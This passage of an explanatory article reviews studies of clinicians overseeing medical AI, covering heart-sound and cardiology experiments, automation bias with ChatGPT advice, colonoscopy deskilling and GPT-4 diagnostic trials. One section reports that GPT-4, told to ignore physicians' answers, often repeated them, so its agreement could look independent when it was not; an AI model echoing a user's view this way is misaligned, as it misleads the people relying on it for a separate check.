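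A physician who believed the instructions had good reason to defer to the system on any single recording. If a listener is 80% accurate and the system is 96% accurate, the probability that the system is right and the listener wrong is $0.96 \times 0.20 = 0.192$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.04 \times 0.80 = 0.032$. When they disagree, the system is therefore six times as likely to be right. The physician's mistake was to keep believing the instructions after disagreeing with the system on most of a block.

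In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer gave final answers that were less accurate than their initial ones. They had often formed a correct judgement and then abandoned it. Requiring an initial answer, a form of cognitive forcing, protects clinicians' ability to form their own judgement, but it can't make them act on it when they think the software is more accurate.

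The figures aren't reliable estimates of what happens in hospitals. The participants heard isolated recordings in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no other test results. Eighteen of the 48 participants (37.5%) were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no detectable difference, but 11 is too few to rule one out. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the later scores. The last block combined wrong verdicts with mismatched graphs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

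An AI that is wrong every time is also an unusual failure, because anyone who recognised it in a yes/no task could reverse every answer and score 100%. More realistically, a faulty system might stop detecting murmurs and call every recording normal, which would still have been right about half the time in this experiment. On the other hand, a real fault might fluctuate or develop over months, and busy clinicians would have less attention to spare for it. The experiment shows that physicians can miss a severe failure, but it didn't measure how often they would miss an ordinary one.

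### When a reviewer improves on the system

The first block is in some ways more worrying than the last, because the AI was working well and participants still did worse than it did. They were right 81% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every verdict. Simple algebra shows how review can make a good system less accurate.

Let $a$ be the system's accuracy. Let $f$ be the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and $d$ the share of its wrong outputs that she overrides. In a yes/no task, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer, so the accuracy of the reviewer and the system together is

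$$a(1-f) + (1-a)d.$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$(1-a)d > af.$$

The left side represents the errors she catches, and the right side the errors she introduces. When the system is accurate, there are few errors for her to catch and many correct outputs she could make wrong.

In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the system was always wrong ($a = 0$), so the participants' accuracy equaled $d$, the share of its errors they caught, which was about 0.58. If $d$ was the same in the first block, their 81% accuracy there implies that $f$, the share of correct verdicts they overturned, was about 0.16. Over 1,000 recordings at 90% accuracy, such reviewers would catch 58 of the system's 100 errors and overturn 144 of its 900 correct verdicts. To break even, they would have to catch 144 errors (a $d$ of 1.44), which is impossible because the system makes only 100.

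Holding $d$ constant is an assumption, since participants may have been better or worse at spotting a single error among nine correct verdicts than at spotting ten errors in a row with mismatched graphs. The first-block result limits how much this matters, because whatever $d$ was in that block, $f$ must have been between about 0.10 and 0.21.

The table shows that a reviewer has less room for error as the system improves. For a reviewer who catches 58% of the system's errors, it gives the largest share of correct outputs she can wrongly override without lowering accuracy.

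| Accuracy of the system | Largest tolerable share of correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|
| 50% | 58% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

A reviewer with $d = 0.58$ and $f = 0.16$ improves any system less than about 78% accurate and worsens any system above that. A software update that raises accuracy past this threshold could therefore turn the same reviewer, working in the same way, from a useful safeguard into a source of error.

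The formula counts all errors equally, but medical errors rarely do equal harm. In the thyroid example, a missed cancer counted 20 times as much as a needless biopsy, so a reviewer who catches one cancer but adds ten needless biopsies does more good than harm, even though overall accuracy falls. When there are many possible answers, a physician can also replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, so $d$ should count only the overrides that reach the right answer.

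### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging oversight. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and they should do no worse than the human alone.

In no block did the participants do as well as both the AI and unaided listeners. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided listeners. The AI got everything wrong in the last block, so any correct answer was enough to do better than it.

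Which standard matters depends on what would happen otherwise. If a hospital is deciding whether to let software clear normal scans by itself, the alternative to review is the AI alone, so the reviewer has to improve on the AI's results. When the decision is whether to give physicians a new tool, the alternative is physicians working without it, and the tool should not leave patients worse off. A tool that normally helps could meet this second standard on average and still fall far short of it during a malfunction, when people most expect human oversight to protect them.

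The second standard is probably more relevant to clinician agency. If a physician would have reached the right answer alone but reaches the wrong one with the tool, the tool has made the physician's decision worse, even if the two together outperform the software alone.

### Cardiologists who rejected correct advice

Physicians can also undermine a good AI output by trusting themselves too much. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) studied how cardiologists diagnose a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. They measure the drop in pressure across the valve by ultrasound, and a large drop makes severe disease easy to recognise. In some patients, the valve is severely narrowed but the pressure drop is modest, often because the heart pumps weakly. Cardiologists often miss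 these low-gradient cases.

Five cardiologists at a hospital in Arkansas read 200 heart scans, half of which showed severe disease according to a panel of outside experts. Each cardiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI's output and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases, but the cardiologists still missed 16.2% of them when they had its output, compared with 20.6% when they didn't.

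The study's main measure was the area under the curve, which summarises how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). It rose from 0.865 to 0.883, and the 95% confidence interval for the change, −0.001 to 0.037, just includes zero. Most of the remaining errors were in low-gradient disease, where cardiologists correctly identified 66% of cases unaided and 72% with the AI.

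On the severe cases, $a$ was 1, so the cardiologists had no errors to catch and every override did harm. Their $f$ was 0.162, almost the same as the estimate for the heart-sound participants. The match is surely a coincidence, since the tasks and the people were so different, but in both studies a share of this size was enough to lose much of the system's accuracy.

The cardiologists' caution may have been sensible. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 patients whom the panel had graded as having moderate disease. These patients had signs of heart damage, so the flags may have been clinically useful, but a cardiologist who wanted to know whether disease was severe had reason to hesitate. In an earlier American validation that Playford and colleagues cite, the software caught 82% of severe cases, compared with all of them here. The panel also made its diagnoses from ultrasound alone, which can't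 always determine the severity of low-gradient cases.

With the AI, reading time fell by 24%, and the cardiologists' decisions about whom to refer for more tests improved slightly. A referral may matter more to a patient than the grade in the report. The AI's manufacturer sponsored the study, employed one of the investigators, and paid consulting fees to two others. The paper also reports a significant improvement in accuracy after leaving out one cardiologist whose accuracy had not improved. The investigators chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves little weight.

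Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists, who said they would need to be 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding an AI that contradicted it. They said that when they disagreed with an AI, they would usually order another test, look at the data again or ask a colleague. The formula above assumes that a reviewer must either accept or override the AI's output. Checking further is a good third option when there is time, because it could catch errors without overriding as many correct outputs, though it would mean more tests.

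Physicians' stated opinions of AI, however, may be a poor guide to how they use it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with advice on the diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, yet the label had no significant effect on their diagnostic accuracy.

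### Wrong advice and explanations

Two of the eight pieces of advice in that experiment were wrong. Among radiologists, 28% got both of those cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Two cases per person are too few to establish that a minority of physicians are gullible, though Gaube and colleagues call those who got both wrong "susceptible". If every radiologist had an even chance of going wrong on each case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to the actual result. In that case, training aimed at a few credulous doctors would not address most of the errors.

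One popular remedy is software that explains its output. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 JAMA study. As Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

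Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reliable model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without a heatmap and 4.4 with one. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the heatmap and 9.1 with it, a small difference compared with the overall loss. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because they had made the heatmaps obviously wrong by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease. The study was an online survey, however, and people may look harder at a heatmap when the patient is real.

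Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study among the more reliable in the field.

Explanations in words may work better. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest improvement, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning may help because radiologists can check each step against the image. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the software used but not what it concluded from them, and a list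 of possible diagnoses can make an answer look well considered without giving reasons for it.

### Learning from outcomes

In ordinary practice, unlike in the heart-sound experiment, physicians eventually see how some of their patients fare. But Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians may not learn when to distrust a system even when they see every outcome immediately.

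In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

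The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100 as 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and physicians again failed to realise this.

The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To discover the error, a physician would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but the average physician treated all but about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive. A clinician who closely follows a tool's advice produces little evidence that could show the advice to be wrong.

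The patients were imaginary and the physicians came from an online recruitment platform, so the effects may differ in size in a clinic. But a failing AI would probably be harder to notice there, because outcomes arrive late and vary for many other reasons. This is one reason for hospitals to monitor a tool's performance across all of their patients, as Schlicker and colleagues recommend, instead of relying on individual physicians to detect its failures.

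### A traffic light for language-model advice

The formula suggests that a useful aid to reviewers would raise $d$, the share of errors they catch, without also raising $f$, the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may raise both, because it doesn't identify which outputs to doubt. An aid that marks the doubtful cases is more likely to raise $d$ alone.

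The problem is serious even among physicians trained in AI. In 2025, a trial in Pakistan gave 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For some of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 14 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) than those who received correct advice throughout. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the average loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

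Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians with similar training to assess six cases, again with ChatGPT's advice available and deliberate errors in the advice for three cases. Half of the physicians, assigned at random, saw the advice alone. The others also saw a behavioural nudge, a small change in how information appears that steers people without restricting their choices.

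The nudge had two parts, according to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. At the top of the panel, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Below that, each recommendation carried a coloured signal based on the average of the confidence ratings that three language models from different companies gave it. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

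Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on a measure of diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Blinded reviewers gave credit for the evidence and next steps as well as the final diagnosis. This is the most encouraging result among these experiments, though the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. Because everyone in the nudge group saw both the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case signal, the trial can't show which was responsible for the difference.

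The researchers also planted the errors, and other language models may spot a planted error more easily than one a model makes on its own. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that had supplied the advice. If all three raters made the same mistake, the light would be green, and a physician who had learned to rely on it would have less reason to check the advice.

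The signal can support a physician's judgement or replace it, depending on how she uses it. She makes better use of her limited attention if she responds to a red light by going back to the patient's history and test results. Her score may improve just as much if she simply rejects advice marked red and accepts advice marked green, but then three language models determine which advice she follows.

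## Skill loss after working with AI: colonoscopy

A physician who relies on AI for months may lose some of her ability to judge cases without it. The experiments with heart sounds and language models couldn't detect this, because the physicians could see the AI's output while they were being tested. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use software to help find polyps.

### What the software does and what the detection rate counts

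During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. She looks for polyps (small growths), especially adenomas, a kind that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. She decides whether the box contains one and removes it if so, and a laboratory later identifies the tissue. She also steers the camera, so the software can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold unless she looks there.

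The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It doesn't measure the share of adenomas she finds, which is unknown because nobody can count the ones she missed. The rate also depends on her patients, since men and older people have more adenomas. It is still useful, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

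The software raises the detection rate while it is on. *Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials that found a relative increase of a fifth. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reports that many of the extra adenomas found are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

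### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after it arrived, to give endoscopists time to get used to the software.

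The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

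On days when the software was on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%. Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025) wrote in *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can’t Replace Your Doctor* that the endoscopists initially found more polyps with the tool. They did find adenomas in a larger share of patients than on days without it, but in a smaller share than before it was introduced, and that decrease could be due to chance.

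### Other explanations for the fall

The later period included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and slightly younger patients, which should have lowered it. The adjustment accounts for sex and age, but it splits age only into under 60 and 60 or over, so it treats a patient of 61 like one of 85.

A change in national policy is harder to allow for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons their records don't show. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether the endoscopists were hurrying.

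The assisted colonoscopies make this explanation more plausible. If the software raised detection by its usual fifth, an assisted rate of 25.3% would mean an unassisted rate of about 21% in the same patients. The endoscopists' actual unassisted rate was 22.4%, so they may have lost no skill and had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation that fits the Polish figures. They suspect that a fifth is an overestimate, because the endoscopists in earlier trials may also have become worse at working without the software.

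The number of advanced adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, was almost the same in both periods, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. This is only mildly reassuring, because the confidence interval includes increases and decreases of up to about half.

In December 2025, the journal published several letters about the study under the paper's title. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

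### Why most trials cannot measure skill loss

Most trials of decision support do not account for any effect of earlier uses of a tool on later ones. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

One common design assigns some people to have the tool throughout and others never to have it. It can show whether the tool helps, but nobody loses access, so the researchers never see how the users would manage alone. Another design assigns the tool decision by decision, much as the Polish trial assigned it day by day. To see the problem with this, let $U_0$ be the detection rate of endoscopists who have never used the software, $U_1$ their unassisted rate once they use it regularly, and $A$ their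 assisted rate. Adopting the software changes detection by $A - U_0$. The change in skill, which Wang and Baiocchi call the *skilling effect*, is $U_1 - U_0$, and a negative value means deskilling. But a trial that switches the software on and off for the same people measures

$$A - U_1 = (A - U_0) - (U_1 - U_0).$$

If endoscopists lose skill, the last term is negative, and subtracting it makes the software look better than it is. If we take the Polish figures at face value, $U_0$ is about 28%, $U_1$ is 22% and $A$ is 25%. The trial would show a gain of 3 points from the software, although detection with it was 3 points lower than before its introduction.

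Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures both effects. It randomly assigns people to four groups. One group has the tool throughout, one never has it, one starts using it at staggered dates, and one starts using it and then loses it at staggered dates. Researchers can then compare, within the same month, people who have just lost the tool with people who have not yet had it. An event such as Poland's suspension of screening would affect both equally.

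Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works with and without the software in a random order. With only two periods, such a trial would need an extra group that never gets the software, because otherwise every endoscopist working unaided in the second period would already have used it. By a standard calculation, the trial would also need about 820 colonoscopies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more after allowing for the similarity between colonoscopies by the same person.

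### Studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Norwegian researchers (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for a lasting effect of the software by following 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without it, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

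The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The measure would also miss any decline confined to polyps under 5 mm.

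Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that skill may dip during use and recover afterwards. The experienced Norwegians may also have been less likely to lose skill, since the software didn't improve their results and they may never have come to rely on it.

The Japanese endoscopists were still using the software, so a recovery of skill after use can't explain their results. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre that installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unassisted detection did not decline. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, of the 53 endoscopists, those with high detection rates at the start kept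 improving in unassisted colonoscopies, while the others stayed about the same.

An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but notes that developers of the software were on the research team. "Robust" seems too strong, because the study had no group that never used the software, and doctors may improve with three years of practice anyway, which could hide a modest loss. Still, a large and lasting loss among experienced endoscopists looks less likely than when the Polish paper came out.

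### Trainees who may never learn the skill

Researchers can compare an experienced endoscopist who loses a skill with her own earlier record, but a trainee has no record of a skill she never developed. Suppose a trainee's unaided detection rate rises from 20% to 25% while she trains with the software, but would have reached 30% without it. A before-and-after study would show an improvement. To detect the shortfall, researchers would have to compare her with trainees who learned without the software.

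The seven less experienced Norwegians had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after losing it. The rise from the first period to the last may not reflect learning, because the three with the lowest rates each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the last period as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The software apparently helped them find polyps but didn't make them better at finding them without it. The study had no conventionally trained group, so it is unknown whether they would have learned more without the software.

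Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They reported better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with the software, but they studied only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the result.

Critics have suggested a plausible way the software could harm endoscopists' skills. In one of the letters about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen and mistook normal lining for polyps more often when the software was on. Trainees who work this way might learn to look for the software's boxes instead of polyps. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that the software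 could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it. But the eye-tracking results concern attention while the software is on, so they can't show how those endoscopists would search without it a year later.

### Which skills can clinicians afford to lose?

An endoscopist who lost this skill would keep her formal authority. She could still dismiss a box drawn by the software or remove a polyp that it had missed. But to find a missed polyp, she has to search the lining herself, a skill that the software may weaken, whereas she can dismiss a box by judging a patch already on the screen. If she doesn't find the polyp, there is no override to record and nobody knows that she missed it. Skill loss can even become an argument for autonomous AI, since a reviewer without the skill adds little.

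Some clinicians think that certain skills can safely be lost. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another of the letters, prefer the term *skill reallocation*, because an endoscopist who spends less effort watching for polyps could spend more on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do next. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

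How often the software is absent therefore matters. Let $p$ be the share of colonoscopies with the software, $g$ the gain in detection when it is on and $l$ the loss when it is off, both relative to endoscopists who have never used it. Overall detection improves if

$$pg > (1-p)l.$$

A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, which randomised groups of colonoscopies rather than individual ones, gives a value for $g$. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the detection rate rose by 4 points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others. With $g = 4$ and the Polish $l = 6$, the software would have to be on in more than 60% of colonoscopies to do more good than harm. If the Polish assisted rate is a better guide, $g$ is negative and the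 software would do more harm than good however often it was on.

This calculation treats all polyps alike, but the software is less consistent at finding sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from adenomas and can also become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any deskilling could be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. Chehade's surgeons could give up open surgery because newer techniques also took care of the complications, but endoscopists still have to catch what the software misses.

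### Attempts to preserve skills

Hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to Diaz (2026) in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practising regularly with the software off and auditing performance separately with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have the same kind of practice, along with structured tests of competence, but they acknowledge that little evidence supports the emerging guidelines for endoscopy training.

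The Polish study incidentally provides a partial test of whether regular practice without the software preserves skill. Endoscopists worked without the software in 47% of the later colonoscopies in the analysis, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the fall reflects lost skill, working unaided about half the time didn't prevent it. In the Japanese study, colonoscopies were similarly split between rooms with and without the software, and the detection rate didn't decline. Neither study tested deliberate practice with feedback, which might work better than routine work without the software.

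Separate audits would give hospitals a chance to notice a decline, but they need a lot of data. If an endoscopist has a detection rate of about 28% and performs 100 unassisted colonoscopies in each of two periods, the 95% confidence interval for the change would extend about 12 percentage points either way. A hospital could easily miss a fall as large as the Polish one in one endoscopist's results, so it would have to combine results from many endoscopists.

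## Diagnostic advice from language models, and the case for removing the physician

An endoscopist who works with detection software still has to steer the camera to the polyp. A language model can take over more of a physician's job. Given a written case, it returns a list of likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the tests to order next, which is much of what a physician would write in her notes. If its answers are better than hers, it is unclear what her review adds. In August 2026, four American authors argued that for many tasks her review will soon make care worse.

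### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

Much of this debate goes back to a 2024 randomised trial of OpenAI's GPT-4 by American researchers. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. All could use their normal reference works and search engines, and some, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

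The physicians with GPT-4 did hardly any better than those without it. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74%, and the adjusted difference was 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 7.6). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician, its median score was 92%, so a physician could have scored far higher by copying its answers.

The comparison somewhat favored the model. The researchers wrote its instructions with care, while the physicians got no training in how to prompt it. Someone had already done a large part of the diagnostic work by examining the patients, ordering the first tests and writing up the relevant findings. Still, the gap was wide enough to suggest a problem in the interaction between the physicians and the model.

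### Changing who goes first

Several of the same researchers then tried to fix the collaboration. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) left GPT-4 unchanged but gave it detailed instructions for working with a physician. The physician and the model each analyse the case. The system then produces a table of where they agree and disagree, with a short critique of every diagnosis, and the physician can ask the system questions before she submits her final answers.

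Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part between December 2024 and January 2025. They worked on the same six cases as in the earlier trial, with the same scoring. The researchers randomly assigned 27 of them to see the model's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. Those first answers also served as the baseline for how physicians do without AI.

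Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians working with it. But the model's average came from only 30 answers, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to the collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. That is plausible, but no physicians in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, so the claim depends on comparing two different groups of physicians. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The second-opinion group also looked at each case twice, which might have raised their scores without any AI. A second look can't explain the result for the AI-first group, whose members went through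 each case once and gained at least as much.

The order made little difference to the total score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10. But 15 of the 19 points for each case were for the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. The other four were for the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would affect a patient's treatment. On those four, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

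Part of the reason may be that the model's analysis was less independent when the physician went first. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for overlap. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly separate list in 14 of the 29 cases where the physician had answered first, but in only one of the 29 where the model had. The model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but it evidently didn't do so consistently.

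This is a problem for cognitive forcing. If the model is given the answer a physician has committed to, it may repeat her opinion back to her, and she may mistake it for independent agreement. The problem looks fixable, since software could obtain the model's analysis before giving it the physician's answer.

Physicians in the second-opinion group improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and lowered it in 12, by a total of 13. It is less clear whether they were exercising judgement. Fourteen of the 43 asked the system no questions, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading its analysis. They may have recognised better reasoning or just deferred to the system, and either would raise the score on these cases because the model was usually right.

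At least one physician did check the model's output. When the model wrote that a patient had a fever, the physician pointed out that a temperature of 99.6°F (about 37.6°C) isn't one, and the model immediately agreed. Everett and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating, because written cases leave out the work of questioning and examining a patient.

### Real patients in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model on patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi belonging to Penda Health, a private network. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to consult.

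The tool, AI Consult, ran inside the electronic record. As the clinical officer filled in the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the entries and returned advice with a coloured signal: green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. Officers didn't have to open anything or ask for help, so the tool avoided the main problem with the NHS stethoscope. They were free to ignore its advice. An earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

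The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool on or off, and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

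The raw rates favour care without the tool and the adjusted estimate favours the tool, probably because the clinics supplied different shares of the patients in each group. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If patients do worse at some clinics whoever treats them, the raw comparison is misleading. The adjusted one is better, but an estimate that changes direction after adjustment should not be relied on heavily. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but the interval extends almost to the halving of failures that they had planned the trial to detect.

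The effect on diagnosis was clearer. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and found that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34).

Some of this improvement may be in the records rather than the care. The panel judged what officers had put in the record, and officers could copy the model's suggestions into it. The researchers found no improvement in the specific decisions they measured, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic or whether officers started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, though these groups of patients were small. Other explanations are possible. Many infections clear up whatever the clinician does, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating high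 blood pressure.

The officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 72%. These figures suggest that human reviewers can leave a lot of good advice unused. But the panel never met the patients, and an officer might have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already tried the drug.

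Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda Health, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance. Agweyu and colleagues report that OpenAI had no role in the study.

### The argument for AI alone

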